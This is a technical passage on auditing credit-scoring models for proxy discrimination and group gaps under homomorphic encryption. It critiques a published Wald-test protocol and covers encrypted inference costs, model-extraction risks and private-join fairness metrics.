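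The statistical test reduces the developer's contribution further. It needs a standard error for each coefficient, which measures how much the coefficient could vary by chance, and the protocol does not specify who calculates these. In linear regression, the standard errors and the coefficients come from inverting the same matrix, so a compliance team that calculates the standard errors from its readable data has already done most of the computation needed to train the model. If the developer calculates them on ciphertexts instead, its computation becomes heavier.

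### Who runs the finished model

At the end of the protocol, the compliance team has a readable model and the developer has an encrypted copy that it cannot use without the compliance team's help. De Castro and colleagues do not say who should deploy the model.

If the compliance team runs the training, the people who judge the model are also responsible for it. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators issued jointly in April 2026, recommends that banks define who is responsible for each stage of a model's life and address conflicts of interest between model developers and validators. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts independent enough to be objective. A compliance team that has prepared the data, chosen the features and accepted the model has done much of a developer's job, so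 a bank would need someone else to review the model. Banks have flexibility in how they arrange this because, under the guidance, the quality of validation depends more on rigour than on organisational structure.

The guidance is not binding. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), states that regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

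For a small-business lender, letting the compliance team run the scoring model might also breach the firewall rule if that team sees applicants' demographic data.

The compliance team could instead give the accepted model to the developer. The developer would see the coefficients only after the features were final, so the lender could still argue that protected attributes had not influenced the developer's choices for that model. The compliance team should not hand over the comparison models, since their coefficients show how each protected attribute relates to the outcome. With CKKS, the team must also take care that the decrypted numbers do not help the developer recover the secret key.

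Even the accepted model can reveal something about the people in its training data. Zhou and colleagues address this with differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record would barely change the probability of any result. The data owner encrypts random noise along with the records, and the developer adds some of it at each training step. The noise could interfere with the search for proxies, which depends on small differences between coefficients. A compliance team could avoid this by testing models trained without noise, then asking the developer to retrain the accepted one with noise for release.

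A third option is to give the model to an operations team that neither built nor judged it. The developer then never sees the coefficients, and the compliance team stays out of individual credit decisions. But if the model starts to perform badly, the operations team must ask the compliance team why, because the developer has never seen the model or the data.

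## Testing whether the trained model uses stand-ins for a protected attribute

The compliance team decides which features to remove by comparing models trained with and without a protected attribute, a method known as leave-one-out regression.

If older applicants repay more reliably, a model that cannot use age will give extra weight to credit history, the proxy for age in the earlier example. Once age is in the model, that extra weight disappears. For linear regression, the size of the change follows from a result that *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls Cochran's formula:

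$$\hat\zeta_i - \hat\beta_i = \hat\gamma \times \hat\delta_i$$

Here $\hat\zeta_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$ in the model without the protected attribute, and $\hat\beta_i$ is its coefficient in the model with the attribute. The attribute's coefficient in that larger model is $\hat\gamma$, and $\hat\delta_i$ is the feature's coefficient in a regression that predicts the attribute from all the permitted features. If $\hat\gamma$ or $\hat\delta_i$ is zero, feature $i$ has the same coefficient in both models.

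### The Wald test

De Castro and colleagues check for chance movements with the Wald test, which divides the squared change by a measure of how much the change could vary from sample to sample:

$$W = \frac{(\hat\beta_i - \hat\zeta_i)^2}{\text{se}(\hat\beta_i)^2 + \text{se}(\hat\zeta_i)^2}$$

The denominator is the sum of the squares of the two standard errors. If the attribute makes no real difference to the coefficient and the denominator is correct, W exceeds 3.84 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability, under these assumptions, of a W at least as large as the one observed, so a W above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

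In their experiment, the coefficient for "Widowed" was 0.0895 without age and 0.0090 with it, and both standard errors were 0.027:

$$W = \frac{(0.0895 - 0.0090)^2}{0.027^2 + 0.027^2} = \frac{0.00648}{0.00146} \approx 4.44$$

The p-value is about 0.035, so the test flags "Widowed" as a proxy for age. This makes sense because widowed people tend to be older, and older people tend to earn more.

### Results on the Adult data set

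De Castro and colleagues ran the test on UCI Adult, a public data set drawn from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Many of the fields resemble those on a loan application, though it is not a lending data set. The training set had 30,162 rows and 87 features. Age was the only attribute treated as protected, although the data also include race and sex.

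The linear models with and without age both reached 83% accuracy. Predicting that everybody earns less than $50,000 would be right 75.4% of the time. The test flagged two of the 87 features, both of them categories of marital status:

| Feature | Coefficient without age | Coefficient with age | W | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never married | −0.0775 | −0.0063 | 12.04 | 0.0005 |
| Widowed | 0.0895 | 0.0090 | 4.44 | 0.035 |

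After they merged the marital status categories into two and retrained both models, accuracy stayed at about 83% and the test flagged nothing. They concluded that the final model was independent of age. They also tried logistic regression on the original features. It was equally accurate, and the test flagged nothing even before they merged the categories.

The paper does not make clear how much of this was done under encryption. Its introduction describes the linear model as trained "in a privacy preserving manner", but its section on the encrypted implementation covers only the training of a logistic regression, and reports no coefficients or Wald tests from that run. As far as the paper shows, the proxies for age were found with ordinary regressions on unencrypted data.

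The test could give different answers under encryption because it depends on small differences between two models. Encrypted training approximates the sigmoid and stops after a fixed number of steps. If one model is closer to its best fit than the other when training stops, their coefficients will differ for reasons unrelated to age. The usual standard errors also assume that each model has reached its best fit.

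### Chance findings among 87 tests

If none of the 87 features were real proxies, a correctly calibrated test at the 5% level would flag about four of them by chance, and this one flagged two.

The Bonferroni correction, a standard precaution, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the p-value must be below about 0.0006. "Never married" just passes at 0.0005, but "Widowed" does not. De Castro and colleagues report this correction, but their protocol does not apply it. The number of tests grows quickly in a real audit. With race, sex and age all protected, 87 features would need 261 tests in the first round.

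The result for a category also depends on which category the model leaves out. A column for every marital status would be redundant, so analysts drop one and use it as the baseline for the others. Here the omitted category was "Divorced", so the test checked whether age explained the difference between never-married and divorced people. With a different baseline, the test could flag different categories. The general form of the Wald test avoids this by testing all the categories of a feature together. De Castro and colleagues describe that form but, for simplicity, use only single-coefficient tests.

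One feature, weekly working hours, had no test because its standard errors were so small that they appear as 0.0000 in the results, with "N/A" in place of W. Measuring hours in larger units would have fixed this.

### Two models fitted to the same people

A more serious problem is in the bottom line of the formula. The variance of a difference between two estimates is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\beta_i - \hat\zeta_i) = \text{se}(\hat\beta_i)^2 + \text{se}(\hat\zeta_i)^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(\hat\beta_i, \hat\zeta_i)$$

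The covariance measures how much the two estimates move together from one sample to another. De Castro and colleagues set it to roughly zero, which would be reasonable if each model came from a separate group of people, but both models use the same 30,162 rows. If the sample contains unusually well-paid widows, the coefficient for "Widowed" rises in both models, and most of that error cancels when one coefficient is subtracted from the other.

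Under the standard assumptions of linear regression, this covariance is always positive. Leaving it out makes the denominator too large and W too small, so the test misses real changes. This is the more dangerous kind of error for a compliance team, because it means accepting models that use proxies.

Statisticians had better methods long before 2020. *Statistical Methods for Analyzing Collapsibility in Regression Models* (Clogg, Petkova and Shihadeh, 1992) gave exact tests for linear regression. *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models* (National Institute of Statistical Sciences, 1997) works through examples using data on 160 American high schools. It measures how the coefficient for "Catholic" changes when other variables enter the model, to estimate how far the more orderly climate of Catholic schools reflects their pupils' backgrounds. The table compares the paper's standard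 errors with those from the *CryptoCredit* formula, calculated from the same published figures.

| Variables added | Change in coefficient | Correct standard error | *CryptoCredit* standard error | Correct W | *CryptoCredit* W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family status | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.160 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Family status and share of pupils on the academic track | 0.322 | 0.103 | 0.183 | 9.8 | 3.1 |

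In the second row, the correct W is far above 3.84, but the *CryptoCredit* formula puts it below and would miss the change.

The Adult results show signs of the same error. Nearly all of the 40 country-of-birth features have p-values above 0.85. If nothing had changed and the test were calibrated, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only about six would be that high. The tests are not independent, but an oversized denominator in the test statistic would produce this pattern. The test also did not flag the coefficient for a bachelor's degree, which rose by nearly half, from 0.87 to 1.28, between the two models.

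The error therefore partly offsets the problem of chance findings. The test probably produces fewer than four false alarms in 87, and the evidence against "Never married" is stronger than the published p-value suggests. "Widowed", and perhaps other features, might still be significant after the Bonferroni correction if someone recalculated the standard errors.

Correcting the formula could leave the compliance team with too many flags. For one feature and one added attribute, the National Institute of Statistical Sciences' formula can be rearranged as

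$$\frac{1}{W} = \frac{1}{t_1^2} + \frac{1}{t_2^2}$$

where $t_1$ is the attribute's coefficient in the larger model divided by its standard error, and $t_2$ is the same ratio for the feature when it predicts the attribute. Both ratios grow with the number of records. In a large loan book, even a feature with a weak link to age could fail, and a compliance team that struck out every such feature might have little left to build a model with.

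The institute's report gives more weight to a confidence interval, the range of changes consistent with the data. A compliance team could decide in advance how large a change would matter, and accept a feature only if every change in the interval is smaller than that.

The institute advises against these methods when the added variable affects the outcome differently in different groups. Its report also covers only continuous outcomes, and loan repayment is a yes-or-no outcome. Yan, Aseltine and Harel (2013), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Nested Linear Models for Clustered Data*, point out that methods for independent records do not apply to clustered ones. A lender's records are clustered if its customers have several loans each.

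### Why logistic regression flagged nothing

De Castro and colleagues took the logistic result to mean that this model had not learned the linear model's bias. Its coefficient for "Never married" did move much less, from −1.06 to −1.01. But comparing logistic coefficients between models is unreliable for another reason, which Williams and Jorgensen (2022) explain in *Comparing logit & probit coefficients between nested models*.

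Logistic regression can be thought of as predicting a hidden score, with a "yes" whenever the score is above zero. Because nobody observes the score, the method sets its scale by fixing the unexplained variance at about 3.29. When a useful new variable enters the model, the unexplained variance cannot shrink, so the score's scale expands and the other coefficients grow with it. This growth can hide a real fall in a coefficient.

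Williams and Jorgensen show this with survey data on the 2008 US presidential election. They measured how much the difference between White and other voters' support for Barack Obama shrank after accounting for age, income and political attitudes. The coefficient for being White fell by 8% in a logistic model but by 39% in a linear model.

The distortion can also cause a false alarm. In an artificial data set, two features were unrelated but both strongly affected the outcome. Adding the second feature raised the first one's logistic coefficient from 2.17 to 4.50, with standard errors of 0.21 and 0.60 respectively. The *CryptoCredit* formula then gives a W of about 13, so a compliance team would wrongly remove the first feature as a proxy for the second.

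They consider the Karlson-Holm-Breen (KHB) method arguably the best remedy. For an audit, the compliance team would predict age from the permitted features and keep the residual, the part of age that the features cannot predict. The developer would then train one model on the features plus age, and another on the features plus the residual. The two models fit equally well and have the same scale, so any difference between a feature's coefficients in the two models reflects that feature's link with age. The compliance team could calculate the residual from its unencrypted data and encrypt it as an extra column. The developer, however, would have to train an additional model for each protected attribute.

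Without such a correction, the logistic regression result on Adult is hard to interpret. Adding age barely changed the model's accuracy, so the scale may have increased very little. In any case, the oversized denominator would have made a real change harder to detect.

### Passing the test with a 60-point gap

Even a perfect version of the test would not measure differences between groups. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and the only permitted feature is whether the applicant has a permanent job.

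| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 20, of whom 18 repay | 80, of whom 72 repay |
| No permanent job | 80, of whom 40 repay | 20, of whom 10 repay |

People with permanent jobs repay 90% of the time and people without them 50% of the time, whatever their sex. A linear model predicts a repayment probability of 0.5, plus 0.4 for a permanent job. Adding sex to the model leaves the coefficient at 0.4, because sex gives no further information about repayment once the job is known. W is zero, and the model passes.

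If the lender approves everyone whose predicted probability is above 0.7, it approves 80% of the men and 20% of the women, a demographic parity gap of 60 percentage points. The equal-opportunity gap is 57 points, since the lender approves 72 of the 82 men who would repay (88%) and 18 of the 58 women who would (31%).

In Cochran's formula, $\hat\gamma$ is zero here, so no coefficient can change, however closely the feature tracks sex. A defender of the test could reply that this result is right because the model uses jobs to predict repayment, not to guess who is a woman. The test is closer to a check for disguised disparate treatment than to one for disparate impact. A compliance team that also cares about unequal outcomes has to measure the gap between groups separately. For the Adult dataset, de Castro and colleagues report accuracy but don't compare the model's predictions for older and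 younger people.

Their conclusion that the final model is independent of age therefore goes further than their evidence. A test that finds no change may have too little data. The Adult coefficient for people born in the Netherlands is about −0.3, with a standard error of about 0.72, so the test could flag it only if it moved by more than 2. The merged marital-status feature also carries some information about age still, since few 20-year-olds are married.

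### Proxies made of several features

Testing features one at a time can miss a proxy that several of them form together. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) look for such combinations in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. For any part of a model's score, including fractions of individual terms, they measure association, which is the squared correlation between that part and the protected attribute, and influence, which is the variance of that part divided by the variance of the whole score. They count a part as a proxy if both are high.

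One study trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities from 90 features, none of which measured race directly. The feature most closely linked to the communities' racial make-up had an association of 0.73 with it, but a combination of 58 features reached 0.85. Allowing the model to use any one feature without penalty made little difference, because the others formed proxies nearly as strong. A protocol that removes features one by one could have the same problem.

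Yeom and colleagues' method would also catch the lending example. The job feature has an association of 0.36 with sex and accounts for the entire score, so its influence is 1. They recommend thresholds not much higher than 0.05 for both association and influence. They also allow an exemption for one feature with a good business justification, and a lender might claim that exemption for employment.

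The method would suit a compliance team that can read the data, because it needs only the accepted model's coefficients and the correlations among the features and the protected attribute. The search took less than a second in experiments. The developer would not have to train comparison models, so with race, sex and age protected, each round would need one encrypted training run instead of four. However, the method works only for linear models and linear correlations, and it could overlook a proxy that is strong for only a few people.

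## Running a finished model on encrypted records

The tests for proxies need the model's coefficients, which the developer may refuse to disclose. A compliance team can still measure gaps between groups if the developer scores encrypted test records for it. The team encrypts only the features that the model uses, and the developer applies its unencrypted coefficients to the ciphertexts. The team then decrypts the scores, turns them into decisions, and matches them to the protected attributes, which it never sent to the developer.

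*HE-MAN* (Nocker, Drexel and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source tool that divides the work this way for neural networks. The developer derives the encryption settings because only the developer knows how many multiplications the model needs. With CKKS, the data owner learns the maximum number of multiplications and the largest range of values inside the model from these settings, but not the weights.

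The compliance team has to prepare the records exactly as the model expects. If the model uses incomes scaled by their average and spread in the training data, the developer must disclose both figures. The team also needs the developer's rule for filling in blanks, because CKKS cannot represent a missing value (Narasimhan, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling*, 2026). For a model that reads text, *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026) notes that encrypting just the final classifier protects the text only if the data owner first converts it into numerical features.

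The developer cannot save the test records and train a later model on them, which is one advantage that the blog post *FHE for Open Model Audits* (2024) describes. The developer could still answer with a different model from the one it deploys. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses this weakness of black-box audits.

### An encrypted logistic regression

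Suppose a lender's model uses annual income in tens of thousands of dollars, debt as a share of income, and the number of missed payments:

$$z = 0.2 + 0.4 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} - 0.5 \times \text{missed payments}$$

An applicant who earns $55,000, owes 30% of that and has missed one payment scores 0.2 + 2.2 − 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.0. The developer receives 5.5, 0.3 and 1 as ciphertexts, multiplies each by its weight, and adds the products and 0.2. Additively homomorphic encryption would be enough for this calculation, because the developer multiplies ciphertexts only by known numbers. In CKKS, the calculation uses one level. If each feature has its own ciphertext, with one applicant per slot, three multiplications can score thousands of applicants at once.

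The sigmoid then turns the score into a probability of repayment, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is 0.731 for this applicant. Han and colleagues' polynomial approximation, $0.5 + 0.15z - 0.0015z^3$, takes two more levels and returns 0.649. If the lender approves applicants above 70%, this person qualifies under the exact sigmoid but not under the polynomial.

The developer can avoid the error by leaving out the sigmoid. A higher score always means a higher probability, so the probability is above 70% exactly when the score is above ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847. The compliance team can decrypt the score of 1.0 and compare it with 0.847.

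It makes sense to apply the cut-off after decryption too. A decision jumps from refusal to approval at the cut-off, but a polynomial can only approximate that jump with a steep rise. A steeper rise takes more levels, and applicants near the cut-off would still get values such as 0.4, which mean neither approval nor refusal. With decrypted scores, the compliance team can also try other cut-offs and count how many applicants are close to each one.

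### How approximation error changes a measured gap

The polynomial does not reach 0.7 until the score is 1.36, which corresponds to a true probability of 79.5%, so it refuses everyone whose true probability is between 70% and 79.5%. The effect on the demographic parity gap depends on how many women and men are in that band. Suppose the exact model approves 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men.

| | Women approved | Men approved | Gap |
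|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model | 30 | 50 | 20 points |
| Polynomial, with 10 women and 4 men in the band | 20 | 46 | 26 points |
| Polynomial, with 2 women and 12 men in the band | 28 | 38 | 10 points |

The same polynomial could therefore exaggerate a gap or hide half of it, even if the model's overall accuracy barely changed.

The polynomial also fails for the strongest applicants. Someone who earns $300,000 and has no debts or missed payments scores 12.2, outside the polynomial's range of −8 to 8. The polynomial returns −0.39 for that score, so the lender would refuse someone who would almost certainly repay. Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026) call this an overflow event in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*. They made small changes to the inputs of an image classifier, and up to 47% of those inputs then produced unusable outputs.

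Kern and colleagues searched for these failures deliberately, so ordinary loan records would probably cause far fewer. But developers usually estimate the ranges from sample data. If the sample includes few members of a group, that group's records are more likely to fall outside the range, and the errors could be concentrated among the people the audit is about. Kern and colleagues prevent overflow by calculating limits that no permitted input can exceed. For logistic regression, this only requires adding up each feature's largest possible contribution.

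Encryption noise is a separate and usually much smaller source of error. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, measured it in a system that checks whether actions proposed by AI agents are safe. The noise changed scores by at most about 0.000012 and changed no decisions in 760 comparisons with unencrypted scoring. They also prove that an error cannot change a decision if it is smaller than the score's distance from the cut-off.

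A compliance team can use this result to calculate the largest possible error in a measured gap between groups. If 2% of women and 3% of men have scores within the maximum error of the cut-off, the gap can be wrong by at most 5 percentage points. With a maximum error of 0.000012, often no one's score will be that close to the cut-off.

### Support vector machines

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained to find the widest margin between two classes. A linear SVM decides by a weighted sum, so the encrypted calculation is the same as for logistic regression. A kernel SVM compares each applicant with a stored set of training records, called support vectors, and adds up the weighted similarities. The similarity function is usually nonlinear and has to be computed for every support vector.

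In *Privacy-Preserving Credit Card Approval Using Homomorphic SVM*, Faneela, Ghaleb and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds on a public data set of 690 credit-card applications, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. Luo and colleagues timed a logistic regression with 1,150 inputs and a kernel SVM with 399 support vectors on one processor thread.

| Model | Encrypted result | Unencrypted result | Encrypted time per record |
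|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM (Faneela and colleagues) | 89.04% accuracy | 90.53% accuracy | 1.75 ms |
| Kernel SVM (Faneela and colleagues) | 97.06% accuracy | 97.51% accuracy | 44.9 ms |
| Logistic regression (Luo and colleagues) | Same decisions | Same decisions | 43 ms |
| Kernel SVM (Luo and colleagues) | Same decisions | Same decisions | 15.3 s |

At 44.9 ms each, 10,000 credit applications would take seven and a half minutes. Both designs encrypt the model's parameters as well as the records. An audit with readable weights needs to encrypt only the records, so the same calculations could run faster. The much longer time for the second kernel SVM suggests that the credit-card result may not carry over to larger models. Faneela and colleagues do not explain how they approximate the exponential in their similarity function.

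The small difference in accuracy, 0.45 points, offers limited reassurance. The test set has 138 records, so changing a single decision would move accuracy by 0.7 points, and the two accuracy figures therefore cannot come from a single pass over those records. Under encryption, precision (the share of approvals that were correct) rose from 96.82% to 98.33%, while recall (the share of deserving applicants that the model approved) fell from 96.58% to 95.16%. Together these figures imply that the encrypted model approved about 3% fewer people. Auditors would need to know which group those people belonged to, but the paper does not compare groups.

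The way the program sets its cut-off could also distort an audit. After decryption, it sets the cut-off at half the batch's average score plus 0.1 divided by the spread of the scores, so each person's decision depends on who else is in the batch. If a compliance team scored women and men separately, and women averaged 0.4 lower with the same spread, the cut-off for women would be 0.2 lower, which would hide some of the gap the team was trying to measure.

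### Decision trees and neural networks

A decision tree makes a series of comparisons, such as whether income is above $40,000, and follows a different branch for each result. The developer cannot see the results, so it has to evaluate every branch. Each comparison produces an encrypted 1 or 0. The developer multiplies together the comparisons along each path and the score at its end, then adds up the products for all the paths. Only the applicant's own path contributes to the total. With CKKS, the comparisons are approximate, so someone who earns almost exactly $40,000 could get a mixture of two scores.

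TFHE can make comparisons more directly. While refreshing a ciphertext, it can apply any function of one variable by looking up the result in a table, but it handles one number at a time and the table limits its precision. HE-MAN uses these tables for neural networks.

A neural network alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions, most commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A developer using CKKS has to approximate ReLU in every layer, and an error in one layer affects all the later ones. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) replaces ReLU with squaring, which takes little computation but turns −3 into 9 where ReLU would give 0. A developer can train a new network to work with squares, but the audit would then measure the new network instead of the one that makes the lender's decisions.

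*Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* fits a quadratic function instead. It reports how often the altered model agrees with the original and how often encryption changes a result. A compliance team should ask for both figures, because two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people.

### Language models by late 2026

Encrypted inference now works on language models with billions of parameters, but it takes minutes per record. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B on an encrypted input of 128 tokens (about 100 words), which took 366 seconds on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

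A lender that uses a language model for a yes-or-no answer needs only one pass like this per applicant. At that speed, 1,000 applicants would take a little over four days on one processor. The developer can save time by encrypting only the applicant's details and leaving its own instructions unencrypted. Fan and colleagues list an earlier system that processed 4,096 tokens, 128 of them encrypted, in 85 seconds, using the slightly smaller Llama-2-7B on eight graphics processors.

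Generating text takes much longer, because the model must run again for every token. Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) combined CKKS with TFHE in *ROSETTA* and estimated that Llama-3-8B would take 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per token on one A100, an older processor, not counting the time to process the prompt. A 100-word explanation of a refusal would take at least 11 hours. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the much smaller GPT-2 takes 77 minutes to process the prompt and 9 minutes to generate each token, but the data owner can stay offline throughout.

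These papers mostly measure quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The approximations in ROSETTA raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity by an average of 1.6%. Perplexity averages over many words, so it does not show how often a loan decision would change. A compliance team would need tests of the approximated model on yes-or-no decisions. The developer can run these tests much faster without encryption by using artificial records.

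### How scores reveal the model

The developer never hands over its weights, but the compliance team can calculate them from the scores. For the three-feature model above, four records are enough. A record of zeros scores 0.2, which is the constant. Changing income to 1 raises the score to 0.6, so the weight for income is 0.4. Two more records give the other weights. Real applicants' records also work, because any four whose features vary enough give four equations in four unknowns.

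Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to copy models they had set up on Amazon's prediction service. The method works equally well if the service returns probabilities, since $\ln(p/(1-p))$ turns a probability back into a score. They also used 1,722 complete records to copy a decision tree with 26 leaves that had been trained on German credit data. Narasimhan demonstrates this kind of attack on a linear model in an encrypted protocol.

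Encryption makes such attacks harder to notice. A company that sells predictions can look for suspicious queries, but a developer working on ciphertexts cannot tell a record of zeros from a real applicant. The developer also cannot see how many slots in a ciphertext hold records, so one apparent query could contain thousands.

Some designs also reveal training data. In Luo and colleagues' kernel SVM, the data owner decrypts a separate value for each support vector and computes the nonlinear step. They note that someone who can choose the queries can recover stored reference records from such values. In a credit model, those records would describe past applicants.

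Encrypted inference systems often don't address model extraction. Neither HE-MAN nor *Cerium* (2025), a system for running large models on several graphics processors, is designed to prevent it.

### What the remedies cost the auditor

**Returning only decisions** slows extraction. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to recover a linear model from decisions alone, roughly 50 times as many as with scores. With 827 queries, they built a copy that agreed with the original more than 99% of the time. These attacks choose each query based on earlier answers, so the developer can make them harder by accepting only one batch of records.

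The compliance team can no longer try other cut-offs or count the applicants close to one. The developer also has to apply the cut-off under encryption, which brings back the approximation error that the team could otherwise avoid. Rounding the scores has a similar drawback, because the developer must round them before the team decrypts them. Rounding also gives less protection. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack, and rounding to two or three only weakened it.

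The developer can hide the scores with less computation by subtracting the cut-off from each one and multiplying the result by a random positive number. The sign still shows whether the model approved the applicant, but the size no longer gives the exact score. But a compliance team could put the same record in thousands of slots and average out the random numbers, and the developer would not see the repetition.

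Query limits conflict with the need for a large sample. To keep the compliance team from solving for the exact weights of a linear model with 20 features, the developer would have to limit the audit to 20 records. With ten women and ten men, and approval rates of about 30% and 50%, the margin of error on the gap in approval rates would be about 42 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, it would be about 4 points, but the compliance team would have far more scores than it needs to recover the weights.

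Query limits are more useful for large neural networks, which have too many weights to recover from a few thousand scores. These limits can still fail if the data owner sees intermediate results. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) attacks a design that shuffles these results to hide the model, and needs only 5,712 queries for a network with 270,000 weights. Another approach is to use less revealing queries. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) finds that an audit can get useful information about fairness while exposing fewer individual predictions.

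**Circuit privacy** means the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the model beyond the decrypted answer. Ordinary homomorphic encryption does not guarantee this, because the noise in the answer depends on the calculation. *Fully Homomorphic Image Processing* (2018) warns that noise could reveal how many layers a neural network has. In a weighted sum, the weights multiply the noise along with the data. The compliance team added that noise when it encrypted the records, so it may be able to work out the weights from fewer records than expected when a query limit was set.

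The usual remedy is noise flooding, in which the developer adds enough random noise to hide these traces. *XONN* (2019) estimated that this would make the encrypted part of Gazelle, an earlier system for neural networks, 3 to 3.6 times slower. In CKKS, the extra noise also changes the score. If it changes scores by up to 0.001, the compliance team cannot be sure of any decision where the score is within 0.001 of the cut-off, unless the developer uses larger and slower encryption settings.

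Noise flooding would not stop the four-record attack, which uses only the decrypted scores. A vendor that gives an outside auditor precise scores from a linear model therefore has to rely on a contract that forbids the auditor from reconstructing the model.

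## Measuring group differences from encrypted results

To compare groups, a compliance team needs only a few totals for each group, not anyone's individual score. Two parties can compute those totals without showing each other their records. In January 2025, xD, an emerging-technology team at the US Census Bureau, demonstrated a simple version in *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing*. In the demonstration, one agency, such as the Census Bureau, knows which demographic group each person belongs to. A second agency has built a model but collects no demographics. For each person in its test data, it holds a flag, 1 if the model's prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong.

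The agencies use a private join, a protocol that matches two lists of identifiers without showing either side who is on the other's list. *Private Intersection-Sum Protocols with Applications to Attributing Aggregate Ad Conversions* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google used one to measure the success of advertising campaigns. Both agencies learn how many identifiers match, and the model's owner also learns the sum of the flags for the matched people. *Official Statistics for Responsible AI* (Lazovich, Walton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The demographic list contains people 1, 2 and 3, and the model's owner has flags of 1 for person 2 and 0 for people 3 and 901. Two people match and their flags sum to 1, so the model's accuracy for this group is 50%. The agencies repeat the join for each group.

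Suppose the joins return 870 correct predictions out of 1,000 for one group and 150 out of 200 for another. The accuracies are 87% and 75%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{1000} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} \approx 0.032$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 5.6 to 18.4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The model's owner can calculate all this from the four totals. The smaller group contributes almost 90% of the variance in the estimate.

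The demonstration used public data. xD's technical follow-up, *Privacy-preserving model auditing demo* (2025), presents it as a way to show what was possible, not as an optimal system. The team hoped the Census Bureau would one day offer "Demographic Disparities as a Service" to trusted partners. In June 2026, xD's news page listed nothing newer than the follow-up.

### Why addition is enough

Accuracy is one of many group measures that are ratios of two sums:

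$$\text{rate for group } j = \frac{\sum_i w_{ij}\, v_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}\, u_i}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is 1 if person $i$ belongs to group $j$ and 0 otherwise. The other two values depend on the measure.

| Measure | $v_i$ is 1 if | $u_i$ is 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The prediction was right | Always |
| Approval rate (for the demographic parity gap) | The model approved the person | Always |
| Approval rate among people who repay (for the equal-opportunity gap) | The model approved the person, who repaid | The person repaid |
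| False positive rate | The model wrongly flagged the person | The person should not have been flagged |

The developer can read its own model's outputs, so it can compare scores with a cut-off before encryption. The compliance team can read $w_{ij}$, so it only has to multiply ciphertexts by known numbers and add the products. Whoever decrypts the two sums then divides one by the other. Additively homomorphic encryption is therefore enough for every measure in the table.

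This approach can also handle some measures that compare people with each other. One common example is how often a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Osoba and colleagues designed a version for LinkedIn, not yet deployed, in which the developer draws the pairs, compares their scores and encrypts only the results, recorded as 1s and 0s.

The choice of denominator affects the measured difference between groups just as much with encryption as without it. LinkedIn's "false positive rate" divides each group's false positives by the total number of people in the group, rather than by the number the model should not have flagged. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, and the model should not flag 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second. If it wrongly flags 10% of these people in each group, it produces 8 false positives in the first and 4 in the second.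 The usual false positive rate is 10% for both groups, but LinkedIn's version is 8% for the first and 4% for the second.

### Estimating race from surname and postcode

xD's design requires one side to know each person's group. Few LinkedIn members have answered the company's survey on race, so its Responsible AI team, which acts as the compliance team, has to estimate race for the rest. The system that Osoba and colleagues described in June 2026 uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that originated in health-care research. BISG combines two US census tables. One gives the racial make-up of the people with each surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each postcode area. For race $r$, surname $s$ and location $g$:

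$$\Pr(r \mid s, g) = \frac{\Pr(r \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} \Pr(r' \mid s)\,\Pr(g \mid r')}$$

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and that 0.2% of Black Americans and 0.05% of White Americans live in a given postcode. Multiplying each percentage by one half gives 0.1% and 0.025%. Someone with that surname in that postcode is therefore Black with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.025), or 80%.

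Location can outweigh surname in these estimates. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, an earlier account of the LinkedIn system. In their mock estimates, someone called Washington in a Puerto Rican postcode is 91% likely to be Hispanic and 8% likely to be Black. The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group. They point out that this assumption fails if, for example, Asian Americans called Kim are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Koreatown in Los Angeles.

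LinkedIn uses these probabilities directly instead of assigning each member a single label. A member who is 80% likely to be Black and 20% likely to be White counts as 0.8 of a person in the sums for Black members and 0.2 in the sums for White members. In the formula for group rates, $w_{ij}$ becomes a probability.

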